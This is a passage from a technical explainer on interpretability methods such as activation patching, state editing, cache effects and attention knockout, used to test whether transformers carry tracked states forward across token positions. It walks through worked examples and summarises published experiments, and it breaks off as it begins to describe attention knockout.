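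Restoring a clean activation at the last position can also mislead. A layer 10 vector from the clean run already reflects everything the lower layers computed in that run, so copying it into the last position often restores the answer. This only shows that the answer was available there by layer 10. Testing how a state moves between positions requires patching an earlier position and letting the last position do its own computation.

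### Same tokens, different history

Editing the text can show whether a model tracks a state, but not whether it carries the state forward or rederives it at each token. If a researcher changes the first number in a list from 5 to 2, every later running total should fall by 3, whether the model chains its updates, stores a total or adds up the list again at each position.

Patching has the same weakness if the donor has a different token at the patched position. Suppose the recipient list is 5, 3, 1, 4 and the donor list is 5, 6, 1, 4, and we copy the donor's vector at position 2 into the recipient. That vector usually holds the position's own number as well as any total computed there. The final total is therefore 16 whether later positions carry the donor's total of 11 forward or recompute the sum using the donor's 6.

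The donor should therefore have the same token at the patched position but different tokens before it. The lists [2, 3, 1, 4] and [5, 3, 1, 4] meet this condition at position 2, where both have a 3 but the running total is 5 in the first and 8 in the second. The table shows the result of copying the vector at position 2 after layer 1 from a run on the first list into a run on the second, for the four small models described earlier.

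| Mechanism | Total at position 3 | Total at position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any, without the patch | 9 | 13 |
| Chained update | 6 | 10 |
| Stored at position 2 and re-read | 6 | 10 |
| Partial aggregates | 9 | 10 |
| Rederivation | 9 | 13 |

If the model rederives the state, the patch has no effect, because later positions read only the 3 at position 2, which hasn't changed. If the model uses partial aggregates, the patch has an effect at position 4 but not at position 3, so the researcher has to check several later positions. This test can't distinguish chained updates from a stored total. Patching position 3 after layer 2 can, because the chained model's answer at position 4 changes to 10, while the stored-total model re-reads position 2 and still answers 13.

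Two kinds of patching experiment give a null result whatever mechanism the model uses. The first patches position 2 after layer 0, where the vectors in the two runs are identical because they encode only the token and its position. The second reads the result at a later position, but not at a higher layer than the patch. By the depth rule, a patch after layer $l$ can affect later positions only from layer $l+1$ onwards, so patching position 2 after layer 8 and reading position 4 after layer 8 always gives the recipient's own total. That result is no evidence for rederivation, and the readout has to come from a higher layer or from the model's output. Both null results are still useful for checking the code.

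Even with the same-token donor, the vector at position 2 could hold a copy of the previous number as well as the total, and later positions might use that copy. Patching position 3 between the lists 5, 3, 1, 4 and 3, 5, 1, 4 can test this. Both lists have the same token and total at that position, but the earlier numbers are in a different order. If later positions take only the total from position 3, this patch should change nothing.

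*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) uses a task with three running quantities, one of which is a count that determines how much the current token adds to another. Reversing one token just before position 32 or 64 shifts the count by 2 but leaves the current token, everything after it and the other two quantities unchanged. The researchers copied activations between the two sequences in 6,144 such pairs and divided the change in the model's prediction by the change that the task requires. They also copied activations back into the run they came from, to confirm that copying alone had no effect. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) changes some of the numbers in a text, then patches the changed positions and the unchanged positions separately at each layer. Patching the unchanged positions can have an effect only through what those positions hold about their context.

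The answer should also move to the value that the donor predicts. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show why a change alone is weak evidence. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the model Pythia-160M prefers the repeated name, "John". Replacing the vector at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had a different name there moved the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. A random vector of the same length moved it to +0.167, so almost all of the effect came from disrupting the original vector. In the running total example, an answer of exactly 10 would be evidence of transfer, while an answer of 11 or 7 would only show that the patch had disrupted the computation.

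### A same-token test in a looped transformer

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, ran a version of this test on a small looped transformer, which applies the same three layers repeatedly. The input is a starting entity followed by a list of relations. Each relation leads from one entity to the next, as "mother" leads from a person to that person's mother, and the model must name the last entity in the chain. The model had trained on chains of up to 11 relations, and the test used 64 chains of 14 relations.

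Each donor had the same relations as its recipient and a different starting entity. The relations were one-to-one maps, so the two chains held different entities at every step. Liang and colleagues copied the donor's vector at the fifth relation into the recipient run and kept it in place for all later passes through the layers. This copying would have no effect if the model rederived the entity at each position from the starting entity and the relations, because it changed neither in the recipient run.

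At the sixth relation, the patch changed the model's top choice to the next entity in the donor's chain in 58 of 64 cases. The final answer matched the donor's chain in 47 cases and the recipient's in 8. Patching the twelfth relation, beyond the length seen in training, gave the donor's next entity in 36 of 64 cases. Later positions in this model therefore depend on the entity at earlier positions, as in a chained update.

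The results were less clear in a control whose donor had reached the same entity by a different route. Without a patch, the model gave the correct entity at the thirteenth relation an average probability of 0.745. Patching from a donor with a different entity at the twelfth relation lowered this to 0.038. Patching from the control donor lowered it to 0.344, although it would have stayed near 0.745 if the vector had passed on only the entity. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that copying a whole vector also transfers other information about the prefix, and that attention from distant positions could still contribute.

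The timing of the copy also matters. A related experiment took the vector for the second entity in the chain either just after the model had computed it or five passes later. The later vector still gave the right entity as its top reading in 96.9% of cases. But when each vector was placed further along the chain, the probability of the correct next entity was 0.650 with the new vector and only 0.038 with the old one. A state can therefore stay readable after the model can no longer build on it. Copying the donor's vector at a single, badly chosen layer may have no effect even if the model carries the state forward, so it is safer to try every layer.

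### Single positions, prefixes, suffixes and windows

Patching a single position is the most specific test, but the layers above can undo the patch. In those layers, position 2 still attends to position 1, which holds the recipient's first number, so position 2 may rebuild the recipient's total. Liang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the replacement in place on every later pass.

Researchers can also patch several positions at once:

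- A prefix patch replaces every position from the start of the input up to position $t$, so the patched positions have no recipient history left to read.
- A suffix patch replaces every position from $t$ up to the one before the last. The last position stays untouched because it already holds much of the answer.
- A window patch replaces a short run of neighbouring positions, and sometimes neighbouring layers too.

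When the two inputs differ in their first token, the patched prefix includes that token, so a model that rebuilds the state from the raw input will also respond to the patch, at least in the lower layers. The two mechanisms differ in how long the prefix must be at each layer to restore the answer.

### Reshuffled objects

Li and colleagues used prefix patches to find out how transformers track the order of a set of objects through a series of reshuffles. Each token stands for one reshuffle, or permutation. There are 6 permutations of three objects and 120 of five. The result depends on the order of the reshuffles. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then moving the first to the end gives ACB, while doing the same in the opposite order gives CBA.

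The dataset had one million different sequences of 100 permutations for each of the two sizes, with 10% of them kept for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the current order after every permutation. The patching tests changed only the first permutation to make the corrupted input, then restored the clean activations up to position $t$ after layer $l$ and measured the normalised logit difference at the last position.

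They predicted the pattern each algorithm should leave. At the start of a sequence of eight permutations, for example, restoring position 1 is enough under any algorithm, because only that token differs.

Under the sequential algorithm, position 2 reads position 1 in layer 1, and the rest of the computation then depends on position 2. The shortest prefix that restores the answer therefore covers two positions after layer 1, three after layer 2 and four after layer 3. The parallel algorithm reads all the original tokens within a fixed number of layers. Restoring position 1 is enough until those reads are done, after which the last position has its answer and patching earlier positions doesn't help. Under the associative algorithm, which builds partial aggregates, the clean information is at position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3, so the shortest prefix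 that works doubles with each layer.

The parity-associative algorithm, the hybrid described earlier, computes the parity in a few layers and gets the rest of the order from partial aggregates. The parity is whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, so the model only has to count the swaps and can ignore their order. If the clean and corrupted inputs lead to orders of the same parity, patching should show the doubling pattern. If the parities differ, then once the model has computed the parity, no patch that leaves out the last position can fully restore the answer. When the results are averaged over both kinds of input pair, the grid should have a middle region with about 50% restoration.

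Probes give a second set of predictions. For the order itself these are the curves described earlier, and the parity-associative algorithm should produce the same curve as the associative one. A probe for parity can tell those two apart:

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the answer | Accuracy of a parity probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer per layer | Rises in a straight line, or stays flat |
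| Parallel | Position 1, then the whole sequence after a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Doubles per layer | Rises exponentially, or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Doubles per layer for pairs with the same parity; otherwise like the parallel algorithm once parity is ready | Perfect from a fixed layer |

A parity probe stays flat if the model does not encode parity in a form that a linear probe can read.

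The patching patterns are the main evidence for the two groups of trained models, associative and parity-associative. Two models could end up in different groups even when they differed only in the order of their training data. The probing results were consistent with the patching results, and every model with an associative probing pattern also had an associative patching pattern. In the parity-associative models, patching located the parity computation at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring a prefix above those layers produced answers with the wrong parity, even when other features of the order were right.

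Other evidence fits the split. The parity-associative models had early attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations. In a model trained on three objects, the clearest such head gave odd permutations significantly more weight at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest figure in an associative model was 3.3%. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch. Li and colleagues could also consistently steer pretrained Pythia models to the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict only the parity.

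The prefix patches include the altered first permutation, so by themselves they cannot show that any single later position holds a usable state. But they show that, after the first few layers, restoring position 1 alone no longer recovers the answer, while restoring a longer prefix does. Positions 2 to $t$ have the same input tokens in both runs, so their activations must contain information that depends on the first permutation and is needed for the answer.

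Suffix and window patches show which positions still affect the answer. Li and colleagues overwrote activations with zeros instead of activations from a donor run, although zeroing risks pushing the model into unnatural states. In the associative algorithm, the last of eight positions combines the last two permutations after layer 1 and the last four after layer 2. The only other input to the answer is then the aggregate at position 4, so erasing positions 5 to 7 doesn't change the answer. In the trained models, the number of positions just before the last one that the researchers could erase without harm likewise grew exponentially with depth. Erasing any single position did great damage in the early layers. In later layers, the positions that mattered were further and further apart, and near the final layer no single position mattered. In a sequential model, the next-to-last position would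 still matter until just before the final layer.

Li and colleagues call the patterns "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for the algorithms. A model that uses the associative algorithm should show the doubling pattern, but other computations might produce it too. The models' depth makes the lack of evidence for sequential updates less surprising. Pythia-160M and GPT-2-small each have 12 layers, so strictly sequential updates could reach only the first 13 of the 100 positions, while the associative algorithm needs only seven layers to reach them all. The lack of evidence for a parallel algorithm is more informative for three objects, because a parallel algorithm exists for that case.

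*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that, for reshuffles of five objects, transformers seemed to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. If the models that Li and colleagues trained do the same, a patching grid for one length may not describe how the same model handles another.

### Short sums, one step at a time

Strictly sequential updates do appear when the sequences are short. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 with rotary position encoding from scratch on problems such as "a=1+4,d=5-a,c=1+d,c>>?". Each step after the first combines the previous result with a new number, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so every result is a single token. After training on problems with one to five steps, the model solved all new problems of these lengths, 99% of six-step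 problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which still have far fewer steps than the model has layers.

Lin and colleagues changed one number in the first step and copied activations from the altered problem into the original one. Patching one layer at one position had only marginal effects, so they patched windows of two layers by two tokens. The effects were largest at the end of each step and appeared in higher layers for later steps, forming a diagonal. The tokens in the later steps were the same in both problems, so the windows there met the same-token condition. A chained update would produce this diagonal, with each step taking the previous result one or more layers higher.

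They then tested whether the information moving along the diagonal was the result of each step or the numbers used to compute it. In the problem "a=4+6,d=a+5,c=1+d", d is 15. One altered version, "a=4+1,d=a+10,c=1+d", changes a but keeps d at 15. Another, "a=4+1,d=a+4,c=1+d", changes d to 9. If later steps use only the value of d, the first version should stop having an effect after the second step, while the second version should continue to have one. As predicted, the effect faded between the second and third steps when d stayed the same and was stronger there when d changed.

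The normalised logit difference does not work for this comparison. When d stays the same, both problems have the same final answer, so the formula divides zero by zero. Lin and colleagues instead measured how much the patch lowered the logit of the correct answer $r$, as a share of its original value:

$$\text{PE} = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r) - \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}$$

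When they repeated the tests with other metrics, including the logit difference where it applied, the path of information looked much the same.

In a separate test, the researchers limited each position to attending to itself and a fixed window of tokens just before it. With a window of six tokens, the length of one step, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window was large enough to reach the previous step's result. With a window that short, the last position cannot read the numbers in the first step directly, so the model must be passing information from step to step. That information could be the original numbers, but the comparison with d held fixed counts against this.

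The same kind of model did not work step by step when Lin and colleagues trained it on problems whose steps came in random order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was about 40% and depended heavily on the positions of the variables. When a step subtracts a number from a variable, as in "b=a-3", the model can add and subtract all the numbers in a row. When a step subtracts a variable, as in "b=3-a", the signs of all the numbers that went into "a" flip, so this method gives the wrong answer. On five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92% with no subtracted variable and 20% with one. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered steps varied only slightly, even on seven-step problems.

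To see what a model with this weakness does internally, Lin and colleagues trained a larger pretrained GPT-2 further on shuffled problems, then patched its activations while it solved three-step problems. They again changed the first number. When no step subtracted a variable, only patches at the number tokens and the output had an effect. When a step did subtract a variable, patches at that variable's position also had an effect. They conclude that the model chains the numbers together directly and skips the variables. That could mean that the last position reads every number, which is rederivation, or that a running sum builds up across the number tokens. An effect at later number tokens, which are identical in both problems, would point to a running sum.

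## Changing a tracked value and checking whether later positions inherit it

Copying a whole vector from a donor run changes everything a position holds about its history. A narrower experiment, the inheritance test, changes only the tracked state within the vector, such as the running total. If later positions carry the state forward, they should show the new value with their own updates applied to it.

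Let $s_t$ be the state after token $x_t$, and let $f$ be the rule that updates it, so that $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. If a researcher changes the state at position $i$ to $s_i'$, a model that carries the state forward should give

$$s_{i+1}' = f(s_i', x_{i+1}), \qquad s_{i+2}' = f(s_{i+1}', x_{i+2})$$

and so on. For a running total, every later total should move by the same amount as the edited one.

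Suppose the edit changes a total from 5 to 8 and the next number is 1. If the next position shows 9, the model added 1 to the edited total. If it shows 8, the model copied the edited total without adding 1. If it shows 6, the edit had no effect there. Most other values suggest the edit disrupted the computation.

### Edit, read, restore

Take the list 2, 3, 1, 4 again, with running totals 2, 5, 6 and 10, and the four small models described earlier. The test has three steps:

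1. After layer 1, change the total at position 2 from 5 to 8. The input number there stays 3.
2. Run the remaining layers and read the totals at positions 3 and 4.
3. Make the same edit again, but hold position 3 at its original activations in every layer, and read position 4.

| Mechanism | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 4 with position 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6 | 10 | 10 |
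| Chained update | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Stored at position 2 and re-read | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Rederivation | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial aggregates | 6 | 13 | 13 |

In the chained model, position 3 adds its 1 to the edited 8 and gets 9, and position 4 adds its 4 to that 9 and gets 13. Position 4 takes its total only from position 3, so restoring position 3's original 6 makes position 4 give 10.

In the model that stores the total at position 2, positions 3 and 4 both read the 8 directly. Position 3 gets 9, and position 4 adds 1 and 4 to the 8 and gets 13. Position 4 uses only the input number from position 3, which the edit did not change, so position 4 still gets 13 when position 3 is restored.

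In the rederiving model, positions 3 and 4 add up the input numbers in layer 1. No later position reads the total at position 2, so the edit changes nothing.

With partial aggregates, position 3 adds the 2 from position 1 to its own 4 and still gets 6. Position 4 adds the edited 8 to its own 5 and gets 13. Position 4 does not read position 3, so the restoration has no effect.

Separating all four mechanisms takes all three readings. In a longer list, the researcher can restore the original activations at every position between the edit and the reading. If the edit still changes the reading, the later position must get information directly from the edited one. This is a simple case of path patching, which isolates routes through the model more generally.

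A real model may partly carry a total forward and partly rebuild it, so changing an earlier total may shift a later one by only part of that change. Researchers then report a slope, the change in the later reading divided by the change they made. A slope of 1 means full inheritance, and 0 means none.

### Making the edit

One way to edit a state is to move the vector along the direction that a probe uses. If the probe reads $z = w \cdot h + b$ and the researcher wants it to read $z'$, the smallest change that achieves this is

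$$h' = h + \frac{z' - z}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The new reading is $w \cdot h' + b = z + (z' - z) = z'$. To change a total from 5 to 8, the researcher adds $3w/(w \cdot w)$.

Editing the state along the probe's direction always changes the probe's reading, but the model may not use that direction. In that case the edit has no effect at later positions, even if the model carries the state forward in some other direction.

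The opposite error is also possible. Position 2 holds its own number, 3, as well as the total, and the directions that encode them may overlap. If the edit makes the 3 look like a 6, a rederiving model will give 9 at position 3 and 13 at position 4, with or without the restoration, which matches the row for a stored total. A second probe, trained to read the position's own number, can show whether the edit changed it.

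Another method takes part of a donor's vector, using a matrix $P$ that keeps only the directions thought to hold the state:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Erasing the "remove tag" in CodeLlama was also an edit to tracked information, though there the only reading was the final answer.

### Editing a count of identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested how far language models can count a list of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas. They measured 205 models, and among those with a clear limit, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. They then edited the count inside six open-weight models of 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning.

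Lists of identical items suit this kind of experiment because a donor with a different count still has the same tokens in the patched positions. Dai and Fan also cite *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025), which located an internal counter that updates with each item and uses the separators between items as a shortcut.

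The depth rule already excludes a chain that adds one item per layer as the explanation for the smallest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model has only 24 layers, so such a chain would stop at 25, but each of the six models gave reliable answers for at least 28 different counts.

Dai and Fan first edited the vector at the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Probes recovered the count there with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.999 on counts held out from training. Dai and Fan moved the vector along the probe's direction to values across the range that each model counts reliably. The answer stayed the same at almost every layer they tested, in every model. The edits were substantial. In the last layer of one model, a shift of 20 items moved the vector by 57% of the distance between two real count states. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme edits in the two deepest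 layers tested sometimes pushed the answer to one fixed value, whatever the target.

Copying the whole vector from a run with a different count did change the answer. In the last layer, the model then produced the first token of the other run's answer in 20 of 20 trials for every model tested. Copying everything except the component along the probe's direction worked equally well, and copying that component alone never worked. The answer therefore does not depend on the component the probe found, which accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two count states. This makes a failed edit along a probe's direction weak evidence that a model rebuilds the state at every token.

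A late patch at the last position shows only that the answer was available there, so the transfer of the whole vector is not evidence of a counter either. The same patch worked at similar depths when the models only had to copy a number from the prompt or look one up in a short list.

### Shifting the count at every item

In a second experiment, Dai and Fan edited the item positions themselves. They recorded how the vector changes from one item to the next and found a small set of directions that captured most of the change. At item $i$, they replaced the vector's component along these directions with the component from item $i + \delta$, with $\delta$ between −8 and 8. They did this at every item from a chosen point in the list onwards, and measured how far the final answer moved for each unit of $\delta$.

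In three models the answer followed the edit part of the way, in layers near the middle of the network:

| Model | Layer | Slope | Random edit of the same size | Edit at the final token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

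The result in the second row is weak, since a random edit moved the answer more than half as far as the real edit did. In the other three models, no tested layer gave a slope above 0.08. Dai and Fan tested only four layers per model, so they may have missed a layer where the edit works.

In every model, the edit had no effect when made a quarter of the way up the network. Dai and Fan conclude that higher layers then recompute the count from the tokens. The edit also had no effect when made after the final token had formed its answer, because by then the model no longer reads the items.

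This experiment shows that the answer depends on what the item positions hold, but it does not test whether one item takes its count from another, because the researchers put the shifted count into every later item themselves. In the example with 2, 3, 1, 4, they would write 8, 9 and 13 into positions 2, 3 and 4, then check that the model answers 13. A model that rederives the total at every position would also answer 13, as long as the answer comes from the last position.

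### Transplanting the last few items

Dai and Fan's third experiment directly tests inheritance. They ran a recipient list with $C_B$ items and a donor list with $C_D$ items. From a chosen layer upwards, they replaced the vectors for the recipient's last few items with those for the donor's last few items, leaving the recipient's text unchanged. They then added $r$ new items that were in neither list. The answer should be $C_D + r$ if the new items continue from the count in the transplanted vectors, and $C_B + r$ if the model counts the text again. With 20 items in the recipient, 14 in the donor and 3 new ones, these predictions are 17 and 23.

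The number of items and the starting layer were chosen on one set of pairs, using a rule fixed in advance, and the choice was then tested on new pairs. In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting the last eight items from layer 8 upwards gave exactly $C_D + r$ in 10 of 13 cases and was within one of that value in 12. In gemma-4-26b, transplanting twelve items gave the exact value in 9 of 20 cases. These were all the cases in which the transplanted count was no higher than the recipient's own. In gpt-oss-120b, 7 of 18 answers were exact.

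Several controls support the result:

- In a sham edit, the researchers wrote the recipient's own vectors back. This changed no answers.
- Donors with the same count as the recipient but different padding text also left the answers unchanged, in 8 of 8 cases for gpt-oss-20b.
- When the transplanted vectors came from an earlier part of the donor list, the answer was usually the count at that earlier part plus $r$. This happened in 37 of 45 cases in gemma-4-26b.

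The last control also counts against the possibility that the transplanted vectors hold only an aggregate of the last few items. In a list of identical items, the sum of the last eight is 8 everywhere, so vectors that held only this sum would have the same effect wherever they came from. The transplanted vectors must hold something about the whole list up to that point.

In gpt-oss-20b, replacing one, two or four items had no effect. If every new item took its count only from the item before it, replacing a single item would have been enough. Transplants that started anywhere from layer 2 to layer 8 worked on every pair used for tuning, while those that started at layer 9 or above never worked. The new items therefore seem to take what they need from many earlier items, about a third of the way up the network.

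Dai and Fan describe the count as recomputed from the last eight to twelve items rather than inherited through a single state. In the terms used here, it is still carried forward, because the new items depend on count information stored at earlier positions, not only on the tokens there. The experiment does not restore some of the new items while leaving the edit in place, so it cannot distinguish a chained update from a stored count that later items re-read. The failed one-item transplant rules out only the strictest kind of chain.

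### Is it a count or a position?

As in Venkatesh's lists of repeated words, the running count of items is also the distance from the start of the list, so a transplant or shift may change a position signal instead of a count.

The padding control removes part of this problem. Extra text before the list moves every item to a later position in the input without changing the count, and the answers did not follow the position. But position still affected whether the transplant worked. When the padding brought the recipient's items closer to the donor's positions, the answers were exact again in 7 of 11 cases. Padding before the list also cannot separate the count from the distance to the start of the list.

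Mixing other items into a list can separate the count of target items from the list's total length. Dai and Fan varied the two independently and trained a separate probe for each. The probe directions were mostly close to perpendicular, with cosines from 0.01 to 0.42, so the models hold some information about the count that is distinct from length. However, the probes trained on lists of identical items did not work on the mixed lists. The models also gave the correct count for only 10% to 48% of the mixed lists, at counts they handled well when the items were identical. The separation therefore applies to a different signal from the one the researchers edited. Repeating the transplant on mixed lists would settle whether the edited signal tracks count or length.

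The order of items can also matter as much as their number. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) prompted Pythia-410M with 200 symbols, of which either 50 or 150 were the letter B. Changing the count shifted the logit difference between two answer words by 0.24 to 3.18, depending on how they arranged the symbols. When they kept the counts equal and changed only the arrangement, the logit difference still shifted by 0.32 to 1.85.

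### Objects that swap places

Dai and Fan also applied the transplant, at the same layers, to object tracking in gemma-4-26b. Three to five objects start at named locations, and a series of swaps moves them. The model tracked one swap perfectly. It placed the moved object correctly in 88% to 94% of cases after two swaps, but in only 40% to 75% after three or four.

Their first design shows why the donor needs the same tokens. The donor differed in the last swap, and they transplanted the vectors for that line. In all 144 questions, the model then placed the affected object at the donor's location. But when they asked which locations the last swap had named, the model gave the donor's pair all 48 times. The transplant had replaced the model's record of the text, so they discarded the design.

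In the second design, the two histories differ only in the first swap. The second swap has the same text in both but leaves objects in different locations. The researchers transplanted only the vectors for the second swap's line and kept all earlier positions at the recipient's values. The donor's first swap either involved a different pair of locations or swapped a location with itself, which changes nothing. The table combines results for three, four and five objects and shows how often the model gave the donor's location for an object whose location differed between the two histories.

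| First swap in the donor | Transplant | Sham edit | All of the donor's cached states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different pair | 168 of 450 (37%) | 62 of 450 (14%) | 318 of 450 (71%) |
| No change | 144 of 288 (50%) | 100 of 288 (35%) | 250 of 288 (87%) |

The transplant raises the rate by 23 and 15 percentage points over the sham edit. The sham rate is high in the second row probably because a model that forgets the first swap makes the same error without the transplant. After the transplant, the model still reported the first swap correctly in all 48 histories of every condition, so its record of the text survived. Editing also made the model less accurate when the prompt stated the current locations outright. It answered correctly in 36 to 44 of 48 cases, compared with 48 of 48 without an edit.

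This is evidence that one line of text holds some of the state from earlier lines, and that the answer uses it. It is weaker evidence than the counting result because the effect is partial, it comes from one model, and no further swap follows the transplant, so the experiment does not show that the model can update a transplanted location.

The effect almost disappeared when the model could reason in writing. Dai and Fan took 40 histories in which the transplant had moved an object and repeated the edit with reasoning mode on. In 38 of the 39 complete replies, the model placed the object correctly. It restated the starting locations and applied both swaps in order, using about 40% more tokens than without the edit. The model can therefore use a carried state when it answers immediately and rederive the state from the text when it reasons.

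### Moving a counter between items in a reasoning trace

Written reasoning can also hold a state that the text does not spell out. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records such as "Seoul received a score of 86" scattered through a long passage. In thinking mode, the models list the records one by one before they answer, instead of answering immediately. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across twelve groups of models.

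The detailed experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B with passages of about 10,000 tokens. With thinking turned off, a probe at the end of each record could read how many records had appeared so far, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. But moving the vector at the last record along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer. Switching off a set of attention heads that read many records at once from the final position changed the count by an average of 54.5% in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, against 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads. Without thinking, then, the final position seems to gather information from all the records rather than simply read a finished total from the last one.

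The researchers tested whether the model, in thinking mode, keeps its place in the list through an internal counter. They used only lists without numbers or subtotals. Qwen sometimes writes such lists unprompted, and for Gemma they asked for lines that begin with "FOUND:". Each passage held ten records. For $k$ = 4, 6 and 8, they copied the vectors at item $k$ over those at item $k-1$ in one layer, then let the model continue.

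Suppose the model has listed five records and the fifth item's vectors are replaced with the sixth's. If the model uses those vectors to track its progress, it should list the seventh record next and skip the sixth. A reverse experiment copied item $k$'s vectors over those of item $k+1$, which should make the model repeat the record it has just listed. A control copied each item's own vectors back.

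| Result | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: next record follows the copied item | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Forward, own vectors copied back | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Forward: the record after that is also as predicted | 24 of 24 | 20 of 21 |
| Backward: next record follows the copied item | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Backward, own vectors copied back | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Backward: the record after that is also as predicted | 5 of 29 | 18 of 22 |

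Shan and colleagues got similar results when they switched thinking off and asked for a bulleted list, with 25 and 21 successes out of 30 in the forward direction. The model's place in the list therefore depends on vectors at the items it has already written.

Those vectors might not hold a count. The copied item names a different city from the item it replaces, so the same-token condition fails. A model with no counter could look for the record after the last city it listed, and the transplant would change which city that appears to be. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors carry the record's content as well as progress, and that progress can vary with order and position. Copying the whole item also worked better than copying only its last token or last four tokens, which is consistent with the effect coming from content.

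The correct second step is weaker evidence of a carried state than it seems, because the seventh record is already in the text by then and the model can use it to find the eighth without any hidden state. The final total would be a better test. After a forward transplant the list has nine entries, so a model that counts the entries should answer 9, while one that uses the transplanted counter should answer 10. The Qwen continuations all reached the 96-token limit, so they could not show which total the model would give.

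### When the trace writes the state out

The test changes when the model writes out the state at each step, because each written state enters the next position at layer 0, where a researcher can edit it by changing a token. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style models on problems with 60 possible states, such as tracking even permutations of five objects. The prompt gives a list of moves $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and the model writes the state after each one, $q_1, q_2$ and so on. The models solved sequences 100 times as long as their number of layers, far beyond the limit for a chain of state updates inside the network.

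Activation patching showed that most of the computation happens in the MLPs of the last few layers, at the position of the latest written state. The final MLP accounted for 72% of the rise in the logit of the correct next state. Because attention reads only the outputs of earlier layers, later positions can use the last layer's output only through the token that the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues then put false states into the written trace. False states before the latest one did almost no harm, but a false latest state, $q_{i-1}$, cut the accuracy of the next state to 0.017. These results are consistent with a chained update through the text, in which the model uses only the latest state and the current move.

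The low score does not show that the model updated the false state correctly, because random guessing among 60 states would also score about 0.017. A model that applied the move perfectly to the false state would score 0, since one move never takes two different states to the same result. The inheritance test should instead measure the share of answers that equal the false state with the move applied.

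Training on traces with a false latest state raised the accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896. After this training, probes at the last position could read the true previous state, although the text gave a false one, up to the final MLP, which produced the correct next state. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the true state from the vectors it computed one step earlier. The probe result fits equally well with the model working out the true $q_{i-1}$ again from the earlier written state $q_{i-2}$ and the move $m_{i-1}$, which are still correct in the text. Editing the previous step's vectors without changing the text would distinguish the two explanations.

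### Reused caches can hide inheritance

An edit can spread only to positions that the software computes after the edit. Suppose the software has already processed 2, 3, 1, 4 and stored the keys and values of all four positions. A researcher changes the total at position 2 from 5 to 8, updates the cache for that position, and appends a fifth number, 2. In a chained model, position 5 reads the total at position 4, which is still 10 in the cache, and gives 12. It would have given 15 if the software had recomputed positions 3 and 4. A rederiving model also gives 12, so the chained model looks as if it rederives its state.

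Reusing the cache has the same effect as restoring every position after the edit. This is useful when intended, as in the last column of the table for 2, 3, 1, 4, but misleading otherwise. To avoid restoring those positions by accident, the researcher can recompute every later position from the edited layer upwards, or edit only the last positions processed so far and then add new tokens. Dai and Fan used the second method with their new items, and Shan and colleagues used it by letting the model continue its list.

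Editing a position's residual stream affects later positions only through the edited position's keys and values, so the edit has no effect on them if the software keeps the old keys and values. Some models also reuse keys and values across layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, the layers above layer 24 reuse those from layers 23 and 24, so edits above layer 24 cannot reach later tokens. Shan and colleagues therefore searched only layers 1 to 22 for the place to copy their vectors.

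Copying keys and values from a donor can also fail. If a model rotates its keys by position, a key copied from item 14 to item 20 keeps the rotation for item 14, so it does not match later positions' queries for item 20. In the counting experiment, transplanting the donor's keys and values transferred nothing. The count did transfer when Dai and Fan instead patched in the donor's residual stream and let the model compute new keys and values at the recipient's positions.

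## Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout stops later positions from attending to an earlier one. Unlike patching and editing, it doesn't change the earlier position's activations. Information moves between positions only through attention, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model needed the blocked route. If the model still answers correctly, the information may have come by another route.

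### The procedure

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method. It adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights:

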